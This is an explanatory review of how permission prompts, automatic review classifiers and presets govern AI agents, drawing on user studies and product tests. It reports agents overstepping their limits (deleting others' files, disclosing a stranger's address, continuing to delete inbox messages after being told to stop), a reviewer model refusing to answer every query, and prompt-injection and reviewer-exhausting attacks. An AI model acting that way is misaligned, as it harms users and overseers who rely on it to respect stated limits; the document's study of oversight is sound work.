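Each product reviewed its own agent's actions, so the table does not rank them fairly. The comparison within each row is more important. Claude Code's classifier blocked 46% of the out-of-scope actions and 37% of the authorised ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The differences for the other two products could also easily be due to chance. These tasks therefore gave no clear evidence that any of the reviewers could distinguish authorised actions from out-of-scope ones.

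The agents often had no way to know that their actions were out of scope. Of the 143 such actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete outdated experiment files within a certain range, and the agent also selects files that belong to someone else. The benchmark's answer key allows only the user's own files to be deleted, but the request doesn't include that limit.

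Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request stating the limits, such as whose files the agent could delete. They had each product review the same recorded actions again, with and without this sentence. With the sentence, Claude Code's classifier missed 8% of the out-of-scope actions instead of 67%, and wrongly blocked 2% of the authorised ones instead of 42%. The other two products approved between 20% and 26% of the out-of-scope actions, down from 80% or more.

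The extra sentence helped the agents even more than the reviewers. When the three agents repeated all 128 tasks with the limits stated, none proposed an out-of-scope action. Without the limits, between 13 and 54 of each agent's tasks had ended with out-of-scope changes. These results show the most that clear instructions could achieve, because the researchers took the limits from the answer key, while users would have to think of them in advance and might leave some out.

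Replacing the reviewer with a stronger model did not help in the same way. With Claude Opus 5.5 as the classifier's model, misses fell from 10 to 1 of the 24 out-of-scope actions, but the model refused to answer every time the second stage consulted it, and Claude Code treats a missing answer as a block. In a separate set of tasks, wrongly blocked actions rose from 23 to 134 out of 224.

Clear limits did not prevent every error either. Codex's reviewer rates how well the user has authorised an action and how risky it is. In one run with the limits stated, it judged 30 out-of-scope actions to be poorly authorised and of medium risk, but approved 16 of them anyway, usually because the effects seemed small or reversible. That policy may be reasonable for a company worried about disasters, but a user who has just said not to touch a colleague's files would probably disagree with it.

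The miss rates for Claude Code's classifier range from 11% in the experiment with paid testers to 54% or more on AmPermBench, mainly because what counts as an error differs between the tests. The classifier is good at recognising commands that look destructive and poor at guessing unstated limits. AmPermBench's requests are deliberately vague, so its rates would not apply to everyday work, where many requests are clearer. Users do have one advantage on vague requests, because they know whose files are whose. Yang and colleagues did not test whether people would use that knowledge when answering a prompt, and the paid testers' results give little reason to expect them to do so late in a long session.

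### Automatic review outside coding

On 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. The company says it used its findings from Claude Code to strengthen auto mode in all its products, but the data it published in August cover only Claude Code.

A little independent evidence comes from other kinds of task. Yang and colleagues also gave the three coding agents simulated banking and workplace-chat tasks, in which Claude Code's classifier wrongly blocked about 12% of authorised actions and Codex's reviewer 0.7%. The 12% figure is far above the 0.4% that Anthropic measured on its own employees' coding, but the tasks contained planted instructions meant to mislead the agent, which may have made the reviewers more likely to block actions.

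Mistakes outside coding can also be harder to repair. Developers usually keep earlier versions of their files and can test an agent's work before anyone else relies on it. But when Meta's agent gave a stranger Matt Robb's home address, the disclosure could not be undone. The relevant limits are also less likely to be written down, since few people who ask an assistant to sell a keyboard would think to tell it not to give out their address without asking.

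## Everyday assistants: approving, delegating and writing rules

A standing rule against sharing private information might have stopped Meta's agent from giving a stranger Matt Robb's address, even if Robb had never thought of that danger. The experiment behind the airport example tested whether people outside the software industry write such rules and whether the rules protect them. People who wrote rules were less protected than people who approved every action by hand.

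### One day under three designs

In August 2026 Yan recruited American adults online, paid them $10 each and excluded anyone who worked in the software industry. The final sample of 113 people spent about 11 minutes on the study. They all supervised the same scripted day of 18 actions, 7 of which were overreach, and saw the same plain description of each action, including any amount, recipient or data involved.

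One group of 34 participants answered a prompt for every action. Another 44 had automatic review, in which a model had sorted the actions before the study began. It let 8 actions run and sent 10 to the user, including all 7 cases of overreach. The remaining 35 participants began by setting four standing rules, choosing "Do it automatically", "Ask me first" or "Never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. The rules didn't cover five routine actions, such as looking up the travel time to the airport, which ran without a prompt.

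| Design | Overreach blocked | Prompts per person | Time spent on decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| Automatic review | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| Standing rules | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than asking people to approve every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1), so about 1.4 more unrequested actions per person went ahead. The rules also blocked 14.5 points less than automatic review, but that difference was no longer statistically reliable once Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Most necessary actions went ahead in all three groups, so the people who blocked more overreach were not simply refusing everything.

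The approve-everything group did much better than Anthropic's paid coding testers, who stopped 13.6% of planted dangerous commands. The plain descriptions may have helped, since judging a $25 lounge pass takes little technical knowledge.

Rules cut the number of prompts by about 40% but saved only 13 seconds on average, and the true saving could be zero. Writing the rules took time, but people would do it only once, so that time would matter less over weeks of use.

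### Rules that decided nothing

Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "automatically" for 10. Sixteen of the 35 participants chose "ask" for all four kinds of action, so they had to approve every consequential action by hand.

This is partly because the rules were broad. Before the simulated day, participants answered two example questions about each kind of action. For spending, one example was a small fee needed for a task they had requested, and the other was an optional pass they had not requested. In 66 of 140 cases, people in the rules group answered the two examples differently, and in 53 of those cases they chose an "ask" rule. That was reasonable, because no single rule about spending can allow the airport ride and stop the lounge pass.

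But people also avoided committing themselves when their answers agreed. In 22 cases a participant had answered "automatically" twice or "never" twice, but only 11 of these became the matching rule, and 10 became "ask". Only 10 of the 35 chose "never" for private information, although both private-data actions in the day turned out to be overreach. They could not have known that in advance, and someone may well want an assistant to read a bank statement next month.

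The rules group faced 245 overreach actions, seven per person. "Never" rules blocked 31 of them, and "automatically" rules let 15 run. The other 199 led to prompts, and participants approved 133 of those (66.8%). Users had explicitly approved about nine tenths of the overreach actions that went ahead. The table shows how often people in each group approved each action when asked.

| Overreach action | Approve everything | Automatic review | Standing rules |
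|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |

The last column leaves out people whose rule was "never", who would probably have refused most often. This inflates the figures but cannot account for the whole gap. Even if participants would have refused all 46 of the actions that never led to a prompt, the rules group's approval rate would have been

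133 / 245 ≈ 54%,

compared with 40% in the approve-everything group.

Some of the overreach was mild, such as a call to confirm a flight, which few people would object to. Excluding that call widens the gap slightly, with approval rates of 32% in the approve-everything group and 61% in the rules group. In the rules group, 56 prompts concerned actions that the same person had earlier said the assistant should never take, and participants approved 24 of them. They may have changed their minds on seeing the details, or been less careful than they had intended.

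### Why the rules group approved more

Yan's experiment cannot show why people with rules approved more. Approval fatigue is an unlikely reason, since the rules group answered fewer prompts than the approve-everything group and about as many as the automatic-review group. The rules group also does not seem to have started out much more permissive, because its approval rate was still 19.5 points higher than the automatic-review group's after Yan took people's earlier answers into account.

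Writing rules may have made people feel protected already. Someone who has told the assistant to ask before spending may see the prompt as proof that the rule works and relax, even though they still have to make the decision. The instructions may also have mattered. People with automatic review knew that the assistant would ask when it was unsure, so each prompt suggested that something might be wrong. In the rules group, a prompt meant only that the action fell under an "ask" rule. This could help explain the difference between those two groups, but people who were asked to approve every action received no such hint and still refused more than the rules group. Nobody has tested either explanation.

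Participants did not notice the weaker protection. Their ratings of control, effort and understanding did not differ reliably between the designs. A vendor that judged its presets by how much control users felt would have missed the problem.

Yan first assigned people to the three groups at random but then recruited more for the rules group alone, which raises a further doubt because these later participants could have differed from the rest. However, the rules group also blocked 25.0 points less overreach than the approve-everything group among the first 94 participants. The later recruits therefore did not create the result, although only 16 of those 94 people wrote rules, which is too few to measure it precisely.

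The comparison with automatic review flatters the reviewer, because the model sent every overreach action to the user. In Anthropic's own test, its coding classifier let through 17% of real overreach. If Yan's reviewer had done the same without asking, the share blocked would have fallen to about

0.83 × 53.9% ≈ 45%,

not far above the 39.6% for standing rules.

People in the simulation could not lose money or messages, and with only 18 actions they had little chance to learn from a bad rule. The results therefore apply best to people encountering four broad rules and an easy "ask" option for the first time. More people might have committed to a rule if the rules had been narrower, such as a spending limit or a list of approved recipients.

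### Matching rules to tools

A rule about spending works only if software can identify which tools can spend money. In the experiment, Yan assigned each action to a rule by hand, so sorting errors could not affect the results. A separate test examined how well a language model could make these assignments in the prototype described earlier.

Yan collected 538 tools built for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to other software. Three people independently labelled 120 of them, and Yan used 20 of these to refine the model's instructions. On the other 100, the model correctly identified a tool's main kind of action 90% of the time, but its complete set of labels matched the human one 69% of the time. Across all 120 tools, the model matched the complete set 73% of the time, compared with 43% for a simpler program that looked for words such as "delete".

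The model was also inconsistent on difficult tools. When Yan had it classify 10 of them ten times each, 5 received different action labels on different runs, while each of 10 clear-cut tools got the same labels every time. Sending uncertain cases to the user helped little because for only 3 of the 120 tools did the model's confidence fall below the level that triggered a question.

The prototype classifies a tool by its name, description and accepted inputs, without considering how the agent is using it. It therefore treats a tool that can both search and delete messages the same way for either action. The tool's developer writes the description, and Yan did not test deliberately misleading ones. Yan concludes that the classifier is not reliable enough to be a security boundary by itself.

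### Predicting what people would share

If people seldom commit to rules, software might infer their preferences from individual decisions. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, recruited 205 people in the United States to train an imaginary assistant. Each person answered 20 questions about which data the assistant could share with its tools to carry out a task. For each piece of data, they could choose to share it always, share it once, refuse once or never share it. In five questions, the assistant also requested data the task did not need.

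More than half of participants' answers again applied only once. On average, they chose "always" for 33.8% of requests and "never" for 10.7%.

People gave permanent permission for 56% of requests about entertainment but only 22% of those about finance. Even among travel tasks, they gave it for 44% of requests involving the calendar but 18% of those involving a cloud drive, which held documents such as passport scans. They were wary of sharing obviously sensitive data, withholding their social security number in 46% of cases, but often shared data that the task didn't need and whose purpose was unclear, such as the name of a workspace.

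People overshared less when they understood what a task needed. They shared unnecessary items about 78% of the time when they wrongly believed the assistant needed them, and still did so about 38% of the time when they correctly judged that it didn't. These choices put no real data at risk, and the researchers had asked participants about their privacy concerns beforehand to make them more careful.

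Wu and colleagues then built a model to predict the decisions. It gave a language model each person's earlier answers, age, education and attitudes to privacy, along with predictions based on people who had answered similarly. It was right 85.1% of the time, compared with 69% for a program that always shared, because 69% of the decisions it had to predict were "always share". With no earlier decisions from the user, the model was right 66.9% of the time, slightly worse than always sharing. Decisions from one to four earlier questions raised its accuracy to 77.7%.

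The full model would have shared 15.2% of the data that people never wanted to share. It made fewer errors when it acted only on its most confident predictions, which were right 94.4% of the time but covered just 25.9% of requests. Out of 1,000 requests, it would have decided 259, about 15 of them wrongly, and left the other 741 to the user.

Even these figures probably overstate the model's accuracy, because the researchers tested it only on "always" and "never" decisions. They left out answers that applied only once, which may depend most on circumstances. Accuracy also varied between people, as it did in the Android research. It averaged 97.6% for the fifth of users who were easiest to predict and 69.7% for the hardest fifth. For one person who shared freely in some areas and refused in others, the model was right 49% of the time.

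### Proposals and products

Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 proposals, published between 2024 and 2026, for letting users control agents, and identified three common aims. Twelve of the systems reduced the effort of setting permissions by accepting rules in ordinary language or predicting what the user wanted. Eleven gave rules a precise formal meaning, and twelve enforced them without relying on a model's judgement. None achieved all three. The aims can conflict, because "don't share anything too personal" is easy to write but hard to turn into an exact rule that a program can enforce.

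An instruction may have no effect if nothing enforces it. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and did not stop when she told it to.

Only six of the 21 systems clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later, and two of those allowed it only between sessions. Two others learned new rules from answers to prompts but gave users no way to prevent or undo this.

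Michael and Roesner also tested five commercial agents in late May and early June 2026, using a test email account and local folders. These products were more likely than the research systems to let users change permissions, but they tended to offer either constant prompts or automatic review that users could barely see or control. OpenAI's Codex did have a visible switch for automatic review, off by default, but it applied to every tool at once.

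In an ordinary ChatGPT conversation, the user had to approve each action covered by a permission and could not approve any in advance. ChatGPT's agent mode, which operated a remote browser, had no permission settings and used Gmail without the approval that ordinary chat required.

### Settings with misleading names

Michael and Roesner set the email-drafting tool in Anthropic's Claude chatbot to "Needs approval" and asked for a draft. Claude created one without asking for approval, and the browser's log showed that the software had marked the request as not requiring it. They reproduced this at least three times in June and July and reported it to Anthropic. Claude told them it had inferred permission from their request, but a chatbot's account of its own software is weak evidence.

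An unsent draft that the user requested does little harm. But someone who relied on "Needs approval" could not know what else that setting would allow without approval, and the only stricter setting was "Blocked".

Claude Cowork had a similar problem with time limits. When it asked for permission to delete files in a folder, its warning suggested that the permission would end when the user started a new task. New tasks did start without the permission, but the old task kept it, so anyone who reopened that task could use it again.

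Anthropic has since changed both the product and its documentation. According to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork*, as it stood in late November 2026, the effect of a tool's setting depends on which of three modes the user has chosen:

| Tool setting | Manual mode | Auto mode | Skip mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always allow | Runs | Runs, usually without automatic review | Runs |
| Needs approval | Asks | Runs unless automatic review flags it | Runs |
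| Always ask | Asks | Asks | Asks |
| Blocked | Denied | Denied | Denied |

"Needs approval" therefore requires the user's approval in only one of the three modes. Anthropic now explains this openly, but someone who reads only the setting's name would still expect a prompt.

The change of default makes this misunderstanding more likely. Anthropic (2026) announced in September that Cowork's abilities would become available in every Claude conversation and that users' existing connections to other services would carry over. Auto mode is also becoming the default, so someone who set an email tool to "Needs approval" when that setting triggered a prompt may now have an agent that sends messages without prompting them.

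In Auto mode, the "Always allow" and "Needs approval" settings also look almost identical to the user, because tools usually run without a prompt under both. But Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* confirms that "Always allow" tools skip automatic review unless the service that provides them has marked them as destructive. A user who switches to "Always allow" may therefore lose a check without gaining any noticeable convenience.

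The new "Always ask" setting does what many people probably expected of "Needs approval", but it has gaps. It covers only the chosen tool, so Claude may get the same information through another one without asking. Selecting "Always allow" for that tool in a later conversation cancels the setting. Anthropic was still rolling it out in late November.

On company plans, the "Always allow" setting can be safer than its name suggests. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* explains that Cowork ignores a member's saved "Always allow" choice for tools that can make changes, unless the organisation permits that choice. The member has to approve those tools again for each task, which may seem like a fault to someone who doesn't know about the policy.

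"Deletion protection" is another name that overstates the protection users get. Cowork asks before it permanently deletes a file, but this does not apply when Claude operates the user's computer by clicking and typing. Claude can then delete files through any app the user has approved, including files outside the folders the user has connected.

Some mode names have improved. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* shows that the browser version's "Act without asking" mode was renamed "Skip all approvals". The old name could equally have described Auto mode.

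The limits on purchases are less clear. The August version of that guide lists purchases among the actions Claude may not take in any mode, while Anthropic's *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork* describes Claude as asking before it buys anything. The two pages may describe different versions of the product. The difference matters to users because a ban would have stopped everyone from buying the lounge pass, while 61% of the people in Yan's rules group who were asked about it said yes.

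Withdrawing a permission is now easy in some places. Users of Claude in Chrome can see which sites they have approved and revoke each approval in the settings. Anthropic's safety guide says Claude can reach only the folders on a computer that the user has connected, but doesn't explain how to disconnect one. Since October, new tasks on individual paid plans have run on Anthropic's servers, with a permission check each time they use a local file. It is unclear whether reopening an old task can still restore its access to a folder.

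## What the cases have in common and where agents differ

Researchers have asked much the same questions about phone prompts, browser warnings, energy grades and agents: how often people see a prompt or label, how often it is right, and whether anyone notices, understands or acts on it. The table gives one measured result for each question, where one exists.

| Case | How often people see it | False alarms | Noticed | Understood | Behaviour | Cost of the safe choice |
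|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Android install screen | Once per app | Not measured | 17% looked | 3% passed a three-question quiz | 20% could describe cancelling an install | The app |
| Android dialogs | Once per app and kind of access | Not measured | Blocks the screen | 4% passed a four-question quiz | 17% of requests denied | Often a feature |
| iPhone tracking prompt | Once per app | Few, since the app does want to track | Blocks the screen | Many overestimated the protection | 54% or more refused | Almost nothing |
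| Browser certificate warning | Once a month or less | Probably nearly all | Blocks the page | 49% right on a two-choice question | Adherence rose from 37% to 62% | The page |
| EU energy label | At each purchase | Unknown, as authorities test few products | Most buyers say they use it | 65% would pay €30 to save about €4 | Share of the worst two grades fell 10 points | Often a higher price |
| Device security label | At each purchase | Unknown | Not measured | Not measured | Preferred in hypothetical choices | Possibly a higher price |
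| Windows Vista prompt | In a third of sessions | Not measured | Some forgot seeing it | 13% could explain it | 91% approved | The program or setting |
| Coding agent prompt | Dozens or hundreds a day | Probably nearly all | Blocks the command | Not measured | 13.6% of dangerous commands stopped | A step, perhaps the task |
| Everyday assistant prompt | 18 in a simulated day | 11 of 18 | Blocks the action | Not tested | 59.6% of overreach stopped | Usually nothing |

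The false-alarm column is mostly guesswork. Only Yan, who scripted the day, could count false alarms exactly. For browsers, *Where the Wild Warnings Are* reports that causes other than attacks trigger hundreds of millions of warnings a month. The researchers reviewed more than 2,000 of Chrome's error reports by hand, then wrote rules to diagnose the most common causes automatically. For coding agents, Anthropic says only that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

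The cases also differ in how often people see a warning or prompt. According to Mozilla's *Designing Better Security Warnings*, 3% of Firefox users see a certificate warning on any given day. That is about one day a month for the average user (0.03 × 30 = 0.9), which fits Google's figure for Chrome. A developer with a coding agent can answer more prompts in a day than the number of certificate warnings a browser user sees in several years.

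### Behaviour changed more than understanding

Chrome's redesigned warning, the iPhone's tracking prompt and the air-conditioner labels with local running costs produced some of the clearest changes in behaviour, although many people did not understand what they were shown.

Firefox's redesigned warning may be an exception. The new text named passwords, emails and credit card details, and in a survey the number of people who said they would try to ignore the warning fell by between 22% and 50%. But Mozilla also changed the buttons, labelling the safe one "Go Back (Recommended)", so the new wording may not have caused the drop. The survey also measured only what people said they would do, and Mozilla gives no adherence rate from its test with real users. Its research suggests one reason certificate warnings confuse people. Participants took the word "connection" to mean that their internet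 connection was faulty, and Chrome's redesigned warning uses the same word in its title, "Your connection is not private".

Microsoft's experimental Windows prompts were much easier to understand, but whether they also led people to refuse more harmful programs is unknown.

Knowledge mattered more in an experiment where no button or colour pointed to the safe choice. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed six programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a silent defect, which broke a requirement but passed the automatic checks. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases (39%). Advanced programmers fixed 57% and beginners 17%, though these groups had only seven and six people. Experience with agents made no measurable difference.

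Defaults, visual design, infrequent prompts and refusal with little penalty have a better record than explanations, but each has failed in at least one case. For a long time, Claude Code asked about every command by default, and many users turned off some or all of the prompts. Chrome's designers had expected a yellow background to help, but it lowered adherence by 5 points. Android's install screen appeared only when someone installed an app, yet few people looked at it, perhaps because nearly every app triggered it. Refusing the airport lounge pass carried no penalty, but about a third of the people who reviewed every action by hand still bought it.

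A default evidently has to be tolerable, and even a rare prompt has to give people information that the last one did not. Randomised experiments provide evidence for the effects of defaults and visual design, but the case for making refusal easy rests largely on comparing the iPhone's tracking prompt with Android's dialogs, which differ in many other ways.

### When danger is rare

Suppose an agent takes 100,000 actions, of which 100 are dangerous. In Anthropic's experiment, paid testers caught 13.6% of dangerous actions and the classifier caught 89%. At those rates, people would miss about 86 of the 100 and the classifier would miss 11.

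The classifier would also review 99,900 harmless actions. If it wrongly stopped 1% of them, which is an assumption, the result would be

true blocks: 0.89 × 100 = 89

false blocks: 0.01 × 99,900 = 999

Only about one block in 12 would prevent harm, even though the classifier correctly allows 99% of harmless actions. If it wrongly blocked 0.4% of them, the rate Anthropic measured on its employees' coding, there would be about 400 false blocks. There would be nearly 12,000 at the 12% rate that Yang and colleagues found on simulated banking and chat tasks.

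People refuse harmless actions too. Participants in Yan's study who approved every action by hand refused 5.9% of the actions their tasks required. At that rate, they would refuse about 5,900 of the 99,900 harmless actions. Anthropic has not published the equivalent figure for its testers.

A classifier can also change what a person reviews. If it passed the 1,088 cases it marked as suspicious to the user instead of blocking them, the user would see 99% fewer prompts than someone who reviewed everything, and the share of dangerous cases would rise from 0.1% to about 8%.

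That share matters because people miss more when what they are looking for is rare. Psychologists have studied this in searches for weapons in baggage and tumours in scans. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more willing to answer that nothing was there, but their ability to tell targets from harmless items did not reliably change. The shift was similar in professionals and novices. Its average size may be exaggerated, since smaller studies tended to report larger effects.

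In one experiment that *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites, reducing the share of bags that contained a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the miss rate. Few experiments have tested rates below 1%, such as the invented agent's 0.1%. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* used millions of trials from a phone game about airport screening and found that players were very poor at detecting items that hardly ever appeared.

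### Why Yan's participants stopped more

In Yan's study, participants who approved every action by hand blocked 59.6% of overreach, more than four times the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's coding testers stopped. Seven of the 18 actions in Yan's study (39%) were overreach, while each of Anthropic's testers saw one planted danger in a whole session.

The search experiments give a rough estimate of how much this could matter. Caruso and colleagues report that miss rates rose from 10% to between 30% and 40% when targets became rare. The odds of finding a target therefore fell from 9 to 1 to between 2.3 to 1 and 1.5 to 1, a drop by a factor of about four to six. The odds that Yan's participants blocked an overreach action were about 1.5 to 1. A drop by the same factor would leave them with a catch rate of roughly 20% to 28%.

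Rarity could therefore explain most of the gap, but probably not all of it. Reading a command is different from scanning an image, so the estimate may be far off. The coding testers also approved most of the dangerous commands early in a session, before they had much chance to learn that danger was rare. But they may already have expected that from their work.

Other differences between the studies also favoured Yan's participants:

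- Supervising the assistant was their only task, while Anthropic's testers were trying to finish coding work.
- They had just answered eight questions about what an assistant should be allowed to do, which may have made them more alert.
- They read plain descriptions instead of commands, and never answered more than 18 prompts.

The testers should have had an advantage, because their planted commands were clearly dangerous, while some of the overreach in Yan's script, such as the call to the airport, was mild enough that many people would want it. The 59.6% average therefore depends on which actions Yan scripted.

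Frequent danger does not guarantee careful review either. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, a third of the tasks contained a silent defect, and participants missed 61% of these defects. In 79% of the misses, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Feedback may matter too. Caruso and colleagues found that rarity had a larger effect when people were told after every trial whether they were right, perhaps because the feedback kept confirming that nothing was there. A developer gets similar reassurance each time an approved command runs without trouble. Feedback that reveals mistakes may have the opposite effect. After Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants the results of their first three solutions, participants fixed 51% of silent defects in the second round, up from 28% in the first, though practice may explain some of the improvement.

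A single visible failure seems to have a shorter effect. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from just six people.

### Where the older lessons weaken

Android's designers defined its permissions, and an app could only choose from their list. Google wrote one certificate warning and tested it on thousands of people. An agent composes its own commands, so nobody can test every request in advance. Zhong and colleagues also found that a prompt may show a command without showing its effect on files. This weakens the lesson that visual design can protect people who do not understand a warning, because a designer who cannot tell what a command will do does not know which button to highlight.

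An agent that explains its own requests could also change how it writes, unlike a browser warning, whose text is fixed. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes that future studies check whether an agent's output becomes more confident or easier to skim as its user tires. The proposal is not evidence that this happens.

The effects of an agent's action also depend more on context. In Anthropic's example, uploading code is routine if it goes to a team's private repository and a leak if it goes to a public one. Anthropic's classifier now checks the destination first. The practitioners in Salerno and colleagues' study had seen agents do more than they were asked while staying within their permissions. The Android researchers advised sorting actions by severity and allowing the mild ones automatically. That is harder with agents because the same command can be mild or severe depending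 on context. An overall grade has the same weakness, since an agent's risk depends on which accounts it can reach and what its user asks it to do.

Attackers can exploit the review process. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to exhaust reviewers or to show them harmless-looking summaries. Google could make its HTTP warning rare by getting sites to switch to HTTPS and exempting private addresses from it. A vendor cannot keep an agent's prompts rare in the same way if an attacker can cause more of them.

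But agents have become much better at resisting planted instructions. In July 2026 Trajectory Labs tested Claude Code and Codex for Anthropic, with 720 attempts against each model. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Even without automatic review, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was 0.09%, so most of the resistance came from the models themselves. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, automatic review reduced the success rate from 19% to 5.8%. The attacks had been optimised against an older Claude model, so an attacker who could practise on the current system might do better.

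A browser user who turns back from a dangerous page has usually avoided the danger, but an agent's actions build on one another. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes contamination, in which an agent keeps and reuses a wrong result, from a cascade, in which one error affects several later steps. Suppose the travel assistant misreads a 9:00 AM flight as 9:00 PM. It may then move the airport ride to the evening, accept a lunch invitation and tell a friend when to expect the traveller. Each request for approval looks sensible given the one before. Android shows its dialogs when an app needs access so that the context can help the user decide, but here the context already contains the mistake. Refusing the last request would also leave the earlier changes in place.

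Finally, an AI model can do some of the reviewing. With the older prompts, a designer who wanted people to check more actions had to interrupt them more often. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) finds, in a model of a reviewer who tires, that asking more often can make the outcome less safe, although it did not test this on people. Automatic review weakens this trade-off because it can check actions without interrupting anyone. In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier's block rate stayed the same however long the session lasted.

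A model's checking can still depend on what it expects to find. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a Claude model reviewed AI-drafted financial briefs and could look up the original figures. It was told to count a lookup as 3 minutes and a missed error as 10 hours, so checking every line was worthwhile once the error rate exceeded 4.5%. When the researchers told the model the true error rate, it checked more as the rate rose, but not in the way their theory predicted. A reviewing model that expects danger to be very rare might likewise check too little.

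A model's accuracy also doesn't show how much work it leaves for people. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. People had to review 29.6% of one system's work and 39.2% of the other's to reach the same reliability target.

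## How to design presets for agent autonomy

The best argument against presets is that the right permission depends on the person and the situation. Michael and Roesner make this argument against any rule that a vendor applies to all its users, and a menu of three presets only replaces one rule with three. A traveller might want an assistant to book rides without asking on a business trip but to ask first on a family holiday. *Systematic Review on Privacy Categorization* (2023) describes a study in which people's comfort with app permissions varied too much for any single setting to suit them all.

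But even without presets, few people end up with a policy made for them. Many keep the default, so the product still applies one policy to a large share of its users. Writing rules from scratch may not help either, since most of the rules in Yan's experiment were "ask". Presets can give people a starting point. *Towards Usable Privacy Management for IoT TAPs* (2025) proposes this for apps that link connected devices with online services. Users would answer a questionnaire, receive a suggested profile and then adapt it. The objection is therefore strongest against presets that users cannot adjust.

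### Levels based on the user's role

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by the role that the user plays:

- **Operator.** The user plans and directs the work, and the agent helps on request.
- **Collaborator.** The user and the agent share the planning and the work, and the user can take over at any time.
- **Consultant.** The agent leads, and the user gives advice and preferences.
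- **Approver.** The agent works alone unless it gets stuck, needs a password or is about to do something consequential.
- **Observer.** The user can only read a log of the agent's activity or press an emergency off switch.

*Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes other scales that rank agents by how well they perform or by the agent's own role. Ranking by the user's role suits presets better, because a vendor can run the same agent at several levels. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision separate from capability, so even a very capable agent can ask before every action. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which rates the risks of agents that companies build for themselves, has adopted the five levels.

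The levels leave much of a preset undefined. An approver signs off on "consequential" actions, but Feng and colleagues list two open questions: how to identify those actions and how to prevent rubber-stamping. Each level also describes the agent as a whole, while a sensible preset might vary the level by action. On the airport trip, it might make the traveller an observer of calendar edits and an approver of purchases.

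### Sorting actions by impact and reversibility

A second group of schemes classifies actions instead of agents. *From Interaction to Impact* (Zhang, Schoop and colleagues, 2024) uses input from 12 experts to list the ways an action on a phone can matter, such as its effects on other people and whether the user can reverse it. The study found that reversibility depends on timing. Some messaging apps let people retract a message for only two minutes, and an order that is easy to cancel today may need a return after it ships.

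Annotators then sorted recorded phone actions into three levels of impact. Minimal meant an agent could act automatically, moderate meant they would want to confirm first, and significant meant they would do it themselves. Two annotators agreed on the level 95% of the time, but on how reversible an action was only 55.5% of the time. People may find it easier to say how involved they want to be than to judge whether they could undo something.

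Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, build a whole scheme on reversibility. It has five classes, each with a suggested policy, which could apply to the airport trip as follows:

| Class | What it means | Suggested policy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | The action changes nothing | Act | Look up the travel time |
| R1 | The user can restore the earlier state exactly | Act, then notify | Correct a private calendar entry |
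| R2 | A further step puts things right at a known, limited cost | Ask, or use an approved budget | Book a ride with a small cancellation fee |
| R3 | Recovery takes another person or unpredictable effort | Ask each time | Give a colleague access to the calendar |
| R4 | Nothing can recall or make up for the effect | Never without explicit authorisation | Post publicly about the trip |

An action belongs in R1 only if the software has recorded the earlier state, the user can restore it without anyone's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. A calendar edit therefore no longer belongs in R1 once a guest has read the new time.

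These classes are hard to assign. When Sufi reviewed 148 tools with help from an AI system, 75 of the ratings (50.7%) matched the draft list and 67 were higher than the draft's. The classes also don't account for the size of the harm or whether the user wanted the action, so a $5 purchase and a $5,000 purchase can both be R2.

*CASEL* (2026) describes software that multiplies the estimated chance that an action is wrong by the estimated size of the harm, and rules out acting directly if the result exceeds a threshold. Whether the action can be undone then determines which alternatives remain, such as a trial run or asking the user for approval. For everyday errands, though, the software may have little basis for either estimate.

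### Three presets and four boundaries

Zhang and colleagues' three levels suggest three presets, in which the agent mostly acts, mostly asks, or leaves the consequential steps to the user. Products have offered more options, such as Claude Code's six modes, but none of these studies compared different numbers of presets. The case for three is that each can differ noticeably from the next.

Three presets may be too few, since the app-permission study found four groups of users. About 12% were uneasy about granting permissions, 23% were comfortable with nearly everything, and the remaining 65% formed the other two groups. Adding presets would still not suit everyone, because four kinds of action with three settings each allow 3⁴ = 81 combinations. It is simpler to let people change one boundary within a preset and mark the preset as modified.

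The boundaries could follow the four consequences in Yan's experiment: spending, sending, deleting, and reading private information. People can recognise these whichever tool the agent uses. Within each category, presets could then treat reversible actions, such as moving a file to the trash, differently from irreversible ones, such as deleting it permanently.

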